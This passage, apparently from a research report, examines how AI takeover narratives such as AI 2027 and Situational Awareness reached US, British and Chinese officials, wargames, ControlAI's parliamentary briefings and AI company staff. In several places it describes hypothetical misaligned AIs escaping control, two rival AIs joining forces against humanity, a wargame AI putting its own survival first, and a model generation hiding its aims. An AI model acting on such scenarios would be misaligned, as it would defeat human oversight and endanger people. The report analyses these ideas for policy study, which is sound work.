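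Sanders addressed AI takeover more directly. In a July 2025 interview, he said that very knowledgeable people feared humans would be unable to control AI and that it might control them instead. He called this the doomsday scenario and attributed the worry to people in the industry. In December he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, which would slow AI development considerably. But much of his case was about workers and the power of billionaires, an argument he had made about other industries for decades, so it would be hard to separate the influence of any takeover narrative from that of his existing beliefs.

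In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a testing programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. It is the proposal most like something a reader of *AI 2027* might write, and the dangers it covers include loss of control and weaponisation by adversaries. But Beall had recommended a programme to measure the same two risks in his June testimony, which is at least as plausible a source for the bill as the scenario. Hawley and Blumenthal had also been working together on AI rules since 2023.

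### Sacks and Trump

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in an August 2025 post on X that the "doomer" forecasts had failed. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many people found underwhelming. Sacks said the pessimists had expected one model to start improving itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking each other, and different models were becoming good at different things. He also argued that AI still needed people to prompt it and check its work. He thought the hard competition among five American companies was healthy because it kept power from concentrating.

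Sacks had a point about the assumption of a single leader. Much of the plot of *AI 2027* depends on one company pulling away from its rivals. If the companies stay close together, it is also less likely that a small committee could end up in charge of everything, as one does in the slowdown ending.

But Sacks's evidence came too early to refute the scenario. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors are only three to nine months behind in 2025, and the gap becomes decisive after AI takes over most of the research in 2027. The scenario would therefore lead readers to expect similar models in August 2025. Sacks acknowledged that the state of the race could change. When the AI Futures Project later graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been slower than forecast but well over half the predicted pace.

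Competition between companies also wouldn't necessarily prevent a takeover. If several companies trained models in the same flawed way, they might all produce misaligned AIs. In AI 2027's race ending, two rival systems join forces against humanity. Sacks's argument works better against the fear that one company or one AI will gain a monopoly on power.

Sacks was in a position to shape policy, unlike the members of Congress who asked about loss of control. He and two other officials signed the White House's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan aimed mainly to speed up AI development and reduce regulation, but it also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for government tests of the most advanced models for national security risks. It justified the research partly on the grounds that the military can't rely on systems whose behaviour it can't predict. A policymaker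 can therefore support some measures that AI safety groups want while rejecting their forecasts. In December 2025 Trump signed an order Sacks had championed, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Trump dismissed warnings of an AI apocalypse in September 2026. He also ordered that artificial intelligence be renamed "super intelligence". The change seems to reflect his dislike of the old name rather than acceptance of the central idea of the takeover narratives. At an AI event in July 2025, he had already said that he disliked the word "artificial" and that the technology was "genius". He uses "super intelligence" to praise existing products, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that they think nobody should build under present conditions.

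The new name will also make political interest in superintelligence harder to measure. Counts of how often officials use the word would rise sharply after September 2026, even if none of them had thought about losing control of AI.

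## Reading the scenarios as a case for racing China

Someone can accept most of a warning about superintelligence and conclude that their own country should build it faster. The argument has six premises:

1. Superintelligence could arrive within a few years.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. China could build it first.
4. China won't stop if the United States does, and no agreement between them would hold.
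5. Whoever builds a superintelligence will control it.
6. A superintelligence under the Chinese government's control would be far worse than one under American control.

If all six are true, the United States has a strong reason to build superintelligence as fast as it can. People who warn about AI takeover have argued for years that superintelligence is near and would be enormously powerful. They also argue that nobody knows how to control it, but a reader who doubts or forgets that part is left with a case for racing.

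### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024, made the clearest case for racing. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, until the company fired him. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He writes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, and could even let one country disable another's nuclear weapons.

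*Situational Awareness* argues that China could catch up because it can make adequate chips, has added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and could steal whatever it lacks. In his own chapter summaries on For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner accuses the leading AI companies of handing China the key secrets "on a silver platter".

Aschenbrenner also sees the danger of losing control as a reason to get ahead. Developers may need to slow down for six months when progress is fastest to check that their AI is safe. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would probably rush on. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see its military value, and a few months of cheating could bring a decisive advantage. He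 would offer China a deal only once America was clearly winning.

A lead helps with safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by stopping development for a while. After years of believing that every month counts, a government would have to stop just when continuing looked most rewarding. In a comment reprinted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what America would do with a one-year lead. It could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Aschenbrenner would use the lead to get a deal, but China would have to accept permanent second place instead of attacking American data centres while it still could. He acknowledges that the temptation to strike first would be tremendous.

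The essay soon reached people outside the AI industry. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised it for a general audience within three weeks, including his prediction that superintelligence would become America's most important national defence project. Ivanka Trump recommended it online that September. It's harder to establish who in the government read it, and much of its reputation in Washington is second-hand.

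Its readers in finance are easier to trace. Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, and Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for the fund based on the essay's thesis. By summer 2025 the fund reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. Its investors were at least betting on his timelines, although they didn't have to agree with him about China. He had a financial interest in the argument, since a national race to AGI would probably raise the value of companies that supply chips and electricity.

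### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made racing to AGI the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. It proposed multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

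One of them, Michael Kuiken, said at a hearing that if China reached AGI first, America would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). When Axios (2025) asked him how the commission had taken the danger of losing control into account, he replied that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese one, and that people would have to confront the risks along the way. His answer was mainly about which government should have AGI, not whether people could control it.

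Aschenbrenner could plausibly have influenced the recommendation, but nobody has shown that he did. The timing fits, because the commission's text was current as of 11 October, just over four months after his essay came out. The content fits too, since both treat AGI as a national security project for which the government would need private companies. AGI hardly appears in the rest of the report, so the idea probably came from a commissioner rather than from the staff's research. Kuiken told Axios that he had "put this idea on the table", explaining that America should expect China to surprise it. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner in the published interview.

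The commission had other reasons to reach this conclusion. Its job is to examine the security risks of America's economic relationship with China, and the Manhattan Project is a standard comparison in Washington for any large technical effort. Its recommendation also omits Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand, to secure the AI companies against spies within one or two years. If the commissioners drew on *Situational Awareness*, they kept his case for a race but dropped most of the measures he wanted to make it safer. An early draft, or an email in which Kuiken recommended the essay to his colleagues, would largely settle whether they used it.

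Some members of the effective altruism movement immediately blamed the essay, and themselves for having helped its author. One wrote that they had cried about it all day. Another commenter, who had little sympathy, said the AI safety movement had always told people that superintelligence was imminent and immensely powerful, so it could hardly be surprised when some of them ignored the warnings and tried to build it first. The comment fairly describes the risk these writers run, but it isn't evidence that any commissioner had read Aschenbrenner.

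The commission offered little evidence for its urgency. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, found no support for this in the 793-page report. He also found basic errors, such as a reference to OpenAI, a company, as a "closed model". Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

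In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was much better than many Americans had expected, which supports Kuiken's point about surprises. But in May he went further, telling an audience that he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so (The Washington Times (2025)). Someone who follows this rule will treat a lack of evidence for a secret Chinese project as a sign that China is hiding it well.

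The commission can only advise. In November 2025 Trump launched an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research, not to win a race to AGI.

### What AI 2027 says about the race

*AI 2027* contains much of the material for the same argument, but Kokotajlo and colleagues disagree with Aschenbrenner on the points that matter most.

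| Premise | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo and colleagues in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence could arrive within a few years | Asserts it | Assert it as a forecast |
| The first to build it gains a decisive advantage | Asserts it | Depict both governments coming to fear it |
| China could build it first | Asserts it | Depict China two months behind, with far less computing power |
| China won't stop, and no agreement would hold | Mostly asserts it | Depict Americans acting on it while China seeks a treaty |
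| Whoever builds it will control it | Doubts it, but thinks a long lead would help | Reject it for a developer that keeps racing |
| Chinese control would be far worse than American control | Asserts it | Don't argue for it |

The scenario's account of diplomacy, which is easy to miss, contains no evidence that China would never stop racing. In August 2027, American diplomats consider what an AI arms control treaty might look like, but the government prefers to increase its lead. China is losing and wants a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere". In October, after the leak about Agent-4, China joins Europe, India, Israel and Russia in calling for a pause.

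These details take up only a few sentences, though, while China's theft of Agent-2 has its own chapter title and a long technical explanation. Some of the wording also lends itself to a hawkish reading. The passage in which OpenBrain's leaders decide whether to stop using Agent-4 includes the claim that a pause "could hand the AI lead to China, and with it, control over the future". This is probably meant as the leaders' reasoning, but the sentence doesn't attribute it to them. Even the hopeful ending has America slow down rather than both countries stop. America can do this without losing its lead because the government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power.

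At least one reader took *AI 2027* as a case for racing China. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten about whether China might agree to a pause, a commenter cited the scenario and said that America would need to move forward if China became a close follower.

Rejecting the idea that developers will control superintelligence doesn't settle whether America should slow down alone, because a Chinese AI could also escape control. Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose that slowing down alone cuts the chance of a takeover by an American AI by 20 percentage points, but raises the chance that China builds superintelligence first by 30 points. Let b be how bad Chinese control would be compared with an AI takeover, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (equally bad). If China would certainly control its AI, slowing down is better when:

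20 > 30b, or b < 0.67

If China would lose control half the time, the 30 points become 15 points of Chinese control and 15 points of takeover by a Chinese AI. Slowing down is then better only when:

20 − 15 > 15b, or b < 0.33

So the more likely China is to lose control of its AI, the weaker the case for an American pause without China. But if an agreement cut the 30 points to 2, slowing down would be better even for someone who thought Chinese control was as bad as a takeover. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether China would stop too, which Vance wondered about in his interview with Douthat.

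### The dispute over Vance's answer

The pseudonymous critic SE Gyges considered that interview proof that *AI 2027* had backfired, arguing that people received the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. If the aim was to make officials take a pause seriously instead of seeing it as a help to China, SE Gyges wrote, it had "failed completely". The critic blamed the thriller plot, which spends so long on the arms race that safety gets lost, and also noted that China's AI is misaligned in both endings, while America's has a chance of being safe. Readers who want safe AI and readers who want America to win can therefore both support the American project.

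One reader replied that this was uncharitable to Vance. The reader argued that American policymakers had been preoccupied with China for over a decade, and that Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't invent their default response to any new technology, "we must beat China". Given where officials started, the reader thought it was a big achievement for one piece of writing if a vice president even discussed a pause over AI escaping human control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was also pleased, and in *AI #117* he called the news that Vance had read the scenario a surprise "in a good way". SE Gyges was unmoved and argued that if you ask policymakers to choose between pausing and beating China, the pause will lose "100 times out of 100".

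The reply is right about where the race frame came from. Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI in his Paris speech, before *AI 2027* came out (Fortune (2025)). Douthat also mentioned the arms race in his question, referring to Vance's earlier remarks. So Vance would probably have brought up China even if he hadn't read the scenario.

But that doesn't answer the complaint that *AI 2027* failed to shift Vance. The claim of progress is also weak, because Douthat raised the idea of a pause. Vance only had to avoid dismissing it, and he might have said the same thing in March. We can't tell whether the scenario moved him in either direction without knowing how he would have answered before he read it. Another defender of the scenario, who had pointed out that the Chinese AI also goes wrong, admitted not knowing how to rewrite it to make the message clear.

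### AI 2040

The sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, deals with China much more directly. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), announcing it on 9 July 2026, say it describes what they think should happen, not what they think will happen. It starts from much the same race, which would have produced superintelligence in 2030. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing, and they delay superintelligence until 2040.

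The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* makes the agreement work by making all research on improving AI public, so that governments can see what is happening and enforce limits. Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly together. The countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI computing power, much as nuclear powers deter one another.

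This is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants America to build a secret lead and negotiate once it has nearly won, whereas the AI Futures Project wants a deal before anyone wins and would give the lead away. The team doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone even if it had one. It also questions whether a victory by an American company would be good. If the company did control its AI, a tiny group, or even one person, would briefly command the world's only superintelligences. The team suspects that the heads of the AI companies justify this to themselves by thinking they would use the power better than Xi Jinping or their rivals.

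Aschenbrenner's main objection to treaties, that either side could cheat, still applies. Public research may reduce the advantage of cheating, since everyone knows the latest methods, but it also gives a secret project a better starting point. The AI Futures Project has published separate supplements on covert projects and on verification.

Many Americans would also dislike a plan that deliberately lets Chinese companies catch up. One commenter in the Astral Codex Ten discussion argued that an AI pause would help China unless it also covered chips and chip factories, where China is behind. Another thought America could stay ahead by continuing to improve its chips during the pause. That might preserve an American lead, but it would also give China a reason to refuse a pause.

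Csaba Tóth, an early commenter on the project's blog who called the document "amazing", thought it assumed too much about politicians. By 2028 they would have to believe in superintelligence and see AI as inseparable from competition with China, although many now treat the two as unrelated. He argued that politicians who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to make a deal about it, and that those who do would probably take over the AI companies instead of leaving something so dangerous in private hands. His comment suggests an awkward problem for the plan, because leaders may need to accept much of the argument for racing before they see any point in an agreement.

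### Whether Beijing shares the concern

The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to believe that China's leaders don't worry about losing control of AI, as American supporters of racing often assume.

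Signs of concern had appeared before the essay. When Lovely criticised the commission, he noted Sheehan's view that a Party document from July 2024 was the clearest indication up to then that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), scholars wrote that Trump's visit to China that May had made the two countries' dealings over AI more pragmatic. Fudan University has also published an analysis of a proposed pause that would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification. It concludes that the pause would need both China and the United States, which is close to Vance's worry but from a Chinese perspective.

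There is also some evidence that China hasn't been running the race that American hawks describe. Panellists at a Davos discussion, summarised in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, broadly agreed that Beijing cares more about getting AI into factories, hospitals and banks than about reaching AGI first. On the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the idea that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". Aschenbrenner could accept the panellists' account of Beijing's priorities, because he expected China to compete seriously only once it had grasped what AGI could do.

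On his reasoning, the *Qiushi* essay might be bad news. A government that fears an intelligence explosion has understood how powerful superintelligence could be, and may decide that it must not come second. China also loses little by talking about the danger, and would benefit if America slowed down first. One essay in a Party journal doesn't commit the government to anything.

The essay is therefore good evidence against the claim that Beijing doesn't share the concern, but weak evidence that Beijing would stop. China would give much stronger evidence by allowing foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, or by accepting a limit on its training runs before America accepted one, because it would lose something if the offer were insincere. America could offer the same kind of evidence in return, since Chinese officials have as much reason to wonder whether a country whose vice president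 promised to go "full pedal to the metal" would keep its side of a deal.

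## Briefings, tabletop exercises and government scenario studies

Some officials encounter ideas about AI takeover in person, by acting out a takeover scenario in a tabletop exercise, hearing a campaigner make the case for AI risk, or working through several possible futures that their own government's scientists have written. These events reach far fewer people than a video does, but the organisers know who attended.

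### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project offers to run its tabletop exercise for groups that ask. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, took part in a session with about a dozen people. He recounts in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that one player was the American president, another was the chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* lists other roles, including China and the head of the leading AI company.

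Each 30-minute round covers a few months, during which AI improves at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. The players choose what their characters do, and a facilitator from the project guides the game and quickly decides what happens as a result.

A dice roll determines the AI's goals, because the team thinks nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as intended. Adler's roll gave him an AI that would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity, though it wasn't evil. He pointed out that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans than his, so the game may be too easy for the humans. But a player who has just learned that his AI is misaligned may scheme more eagerly than a real misaligned AI would.

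The starting assumptions greatly affect the outcome of a game. One participant described two games. In the first, a competent and very worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried country, while the other players acted as they expected their characters to act in real life. China had too little computing power and international influence to pressure the United States, and the AIs won easily. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly.

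Two games are too few to show which country has to want a pause. The exercise also can't test whether AI will advance as fast as *AI 2027* predicts, since it takes that pace as given. Games that end like the scenario don't independently confirm it either, because Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 of these exercises when they wrote it.

Players have told the AI Futures Project that its exercise helped them work out how AI might develop. One player thought they had learned about as much from a similar 90-minute game as from the project's version, which took more than six hours.

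It's also hard to find out which officials have played, because at least some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who was there. The project would like to put a version online, with AI models playing the other characters, and eventually have millions of people play it. It could then measure whether the game changes players' minds by asking them the same questions before and after.

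### RAND and Intelligence Rising

The players in RAND's exercises are all on the same side, acting as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They meet during a crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present options, and the group recommends a course of action to the president.

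RAND has reported on three of these scenarios under the title *Infinite Potential*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran "Two Moonshots" six times, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran "Robot Insurgency" four times. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran "Viral Uplift" ten times, with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In that scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic. These numbers are good evidence that officials have spent time on AI crises, but "Viral Uplift" is about people misusing AI rather than AI taking over.

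Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed an older game, Intelligence Rising, to let decision-makers test their assumptions, according to *Intelligence Rising* by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The game usually has four teams, which play governments and AI companies.

The developers have published lessons from 43 games, which took almost 200 hours in total. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports their main finding, that companies in the games usually end up racing, "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". Governments that think they are losing sometimes attack to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

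These findings come from the facilitators' own experience, and facilitators also influence what happens in the games. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players then had to act on the moderator's judgement, which may well have been right.

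### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, argues its case directly. Leticia García Martínez leads its work with British parliamentarians, most of whom knew little about AI beyond occasional use of ChatGPT. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains that she starts by showing them a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with the list of scientists and company heads who signed it. She doesn't start with a story about an AI escaping, because this can seem abrupt to someone new to the subject.

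She then explains how developers train AI, describes tests in which models have schemed, and asks why AI should face weaker safety standards than bridges or medicines. She keeps the arguments simple because parliamentarians who back the campaign will have to explain their support in their own words. She ends by asking them to sign ControlAI's own statement.

Early on, staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about a third of those she met had signed. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had briefed 126 and the campaign had more than 100 supporters.

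The campaign therefore gained at least 75 supporters while she briefed only about 55 more parliamentarians. Some probably signed months after meeting her, or after meeting one of her colleagues. She also says recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, as they introduced her to other members and more constituents wrote in. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers, and estimates that about 48.5% of parliamentarians sign after a meeting.

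Persistence helped her mostly in getting first meetings. She wrote repeatedly to people who hadn't replied, and some thanked her for it. Of her roughly 150 meetings, 140 were introductory.

A signature is easier to check than a player's claim that a game was useful, but signing ControlAI's statement doesn't show that someone expects a takeover. The statement reports what experts have said about extinction, warns that superintelligence would endanger security, and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Someone who cares mainly about that regulation could sign it. Parliamentarians who agree to a meeting may also be more sympathetic than those who don't. García Martínez herself partly credits deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

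One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up practical next steps earlier in briefings. Reagan's response to *WarGames* also suggests that it helps to have such steps ready, since his question about the film led to an order partly because officials had one available.

ControlAI has since drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, though Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. Eleven MPs from three parties have also backed an amendment on catastrophic AI risk. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

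ControlAI had staff whose job was to meet parliamentarians and ask for a signature, and the AI Futures Project puts much less effort into this, so ControlAI's success doesn't show that argument works better than a scenario. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said its first priority was to be correct and its second was to explain its ideas to a wide audience. Reaching particular powerful groups was "maybe third priority", though the project does talk to people in government.

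### British and European scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. More than 70 experts contributed. The team chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable and how safe AI would become, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative among the remaining 13.

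The update, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out on 15 June 2026 with five new futures:

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few people adopt it, and there is less disruption than expected |
| Open Frontier | The same | Many people adopt it, and security measures struggle to contain the harm |
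| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms and people stay involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many people lose their jobs, and most of the profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Misaligned systems pose severe risks while countries and companies race |

Take-Off is the scenario closest to *AI 2027*. The scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new, so that a department can add its own policy and consider what would change. The Government Office for Science says departments have widely used the earlier set of scenarios. This suggests that thinking about misaligned AI has become routine for some civil servants, but it is not evidence that this has changed any policy.

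The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each. It looks a lot like *AI 2027*, with dated chapters and invented companies. In one ending, a company called OmniAI releases a powerful model in late 2027 for anyone to download. By December a research group has removed the model's safeguards, and hackers soon use it to attack shops and local governments.

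In its methodology, the Centre for Future Generations says it got informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. It also took early ideas about what to track, such as the supply of computing power, from Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post. The Centre finished its work in April 2025, so the feedback probably came mostly from conversations before *AI 2027* was public. It is unclear how much these conversations changed the Centre's scenarios.

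The Government Office for Science's scenarios help officials find policies that would work in several futures. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would be useful in both the Open Frontier and Take-Off scenarios. *AI 2027* is a forecast, so it can turn out right or wrong, but the Office doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are and says the real future will include parts of each.

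The method is less helpful when a policy pays off in only one future. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. If p is the probability of Take-Off, the measure is worth its cost when:

20p > 1, or p > 5%

An official can't make that decision without some view of p. The Centre for Future Generations seems to recognise this problem. It recommends in *The closing window for AI governance* that governments combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

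A set of scenarios isn't neutral even without probabilities, because someone has to choose which futures to include. The Centre left out futures in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did this because misuse matters more for policy, not because it thought such futures were unlikely. A reader who took its ten endings as a fair sample of what might happen would therefore probably overestimate the danger from open models.

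### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project also wants people to use scenarios to test policy proposals. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer should ask what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests. A proposal that sounds good in general terms may turn out to depend on a rival doing nothing.

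One of the project's examples is strict liability, which would make AI companies pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they had been careful. If Congress passed such a law in 2026, events could still follow *AI 2027* until the story's central decision, when OpenBrain must choose whether to keep using Agent-4. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of the model. There might then be no court left to make it pay, so the law gives it little reason to avoid the worst outcome. If it stops, its Chinese rival takes the lead, which American liability law does nothing to prevent. The law may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it doesn't help with this decision.

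The project accepts that liability might work well in a different scenario, such as one in which criminals misuse AI but the courts survive and companies have to pay, and that it might be useful as part of a larger package. The test therefore shows only that liability fails in *AI 2027*, and someone who finds that scenario implausible has little reason to give up on liability.

The project lists other weaknesses. A story doesn't show which of its details the writer is sure about, it takes a busy official longer to read than a list of principles, and writing it can make the writer too confident that it will come true. One reader objected that leaders like Trump often don't act in their country's interests. The project replied that a plan can depend on a leader behaving irrationally, as long as its author says so and explains why to expect it.

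The method exposed a flaw in the project's own plan. While drafting what became *AI 2040*, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme to develop it, which changed the policies they wanted to see now.

People who doubt the takeover narratives can use the method too. According to the project, Neil Chilson, who dismissed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Reason*, had already explored using scenarios to find flaws in AI bills. Officials could also test a proposal against all five British scenarios instead of only *AI 2027*. Liability would probably work badly in Take-Off, for the reasons above, but it might do some good in Transformation Economy, where AI is powerful and a company that causes harm can still be taken to court.

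## Discussion and safety priorities inside AI companies

AI company staff decide how to train models, what to test them for and when to stop using them. If a takeover narrative changed their priorities, it could affect AI safety without any new law.

Some staff certainly met the ideas in *AI 2027*. Its authors gave a talk at OpenAI within weeks of publication, though Kokotajlo and colleagues mention it only in passing and don't describe the audience or its reaction. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also played the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise. A few people with ties to the companies did something more specific:

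| Person | Position when the work came out | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | Co-founder of Anthropic | Praised *AI 2027* |
| Saffron Huang | Researcher at Anthropic | Criticised *AI 2027* |
| Boaz Barak | Researcher at OpenAI | Disputed the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Sam Bowman | Researcher at Anthropic | Gave feedback on *AI 2027* before publication |
| Neel Nanda | Researcher at Google DeepMind | The same |
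| Steven Adler, Miles Brundage | Had left OpenAI | The same |

Giving feedback doesn't imply agreement. The project also thanks Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about the current approach to AI.

Clark is the only company leader in the table. Eleven days after the scenario came out, Clark (2025) wrote in issue 408 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that it was "very, very good, and likely much of it will come true." He was struck by how little governments do in the story. They help with infrastructure and security and eventually negotiate treaties, but companies make the decisions that matter, which he found "deeply worrying".

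Clark probably didn't get his expectations about the pace of AI from *AI 2027*. The dates he later gave Congress had already appeared in a March 2025 Politico interview, quoted in Willison (2025), before *AI 2027* was published. He also doubted that a vivid warning would easily move governments. In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) imagined a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a war, a trade crisis and terrorist plots when an earnest young person announces that "something akin to god is coming in two years". He wrote that people who say such things often don't realise how crazy they sound.

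His colleague Huang thought the scenario could do harm. She argued that Kokotajlo and his co-authors made frightening outcomes look unavoidable and obscured both their key assumptions and the points where people could still act, and that this made those outcomes more likely. The two Anthropic employees drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same text, so there is no single company reaction to measure.

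Barak disputed the book's claim that developers get no second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test safety methods only on AIs that are not yet able to defeat humanity, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that is. Barak replied that there is no sharp line between the two, because companies release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. For a takeover to come as a surprise, one generation would have to hide its aims perfectly and wait for a later generation to act on them. He expects smaller failures to happen first and researchers to learn from them.

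Barak's critics answered that a weak AI may behave well only because it can't win, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. They also said that companies already see failures and patch the symptoms without fixing the cause. Barak had considered the book's case in detail and still disagreed, so exposure to the argument isn't enough to persuade everyone who works on the problem.

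### Ideas that came from the companies

*AI 2027* may resemble what AI companies now do because it describes plans they already had. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, did scenario planning as part of his work at OpenAI, and *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among its sources. He told 80,000 Hours that the companies' actual plan was to automate AI research first, as the fictional company OpenBrain does in the scenario. He thought the story would seem less wild to the companies' staff than to other people because many staff expected something like it, and part of his aim was to let everyone else know that.

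One online critic suspected that Kokotajlo had absorbed OpenAI's assumptions. A defender who knew him before he worked there replied that he already held much the same views then. The dates support the defender, since Kokotajlo published his 2021 forecast the year before he joined.

Kokotajlo also thinks both endings correspond to what staff are trying to do. He said most are in effect aiming for the race ending, because they expect to solve alignment as they go and see no need to slow down. A significant minority want to get ahead and then use some of the lead for safety work, roughly as in the slowdown ending. He disagrees with them and calls that path "incredibly terrifying" because humanity survives it mainly by luck. Someone in that minority could still finish *AI 2027* feeling that it supported their plan.

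Kokotajlo's account of staff opinion is anecdotal. He knows many people at the companies, but he left one of them over safety and probably hears most from those who share his concerns. When he described what security staff believe about Chinese spying, he said that his team hadn't surveyed everybody.

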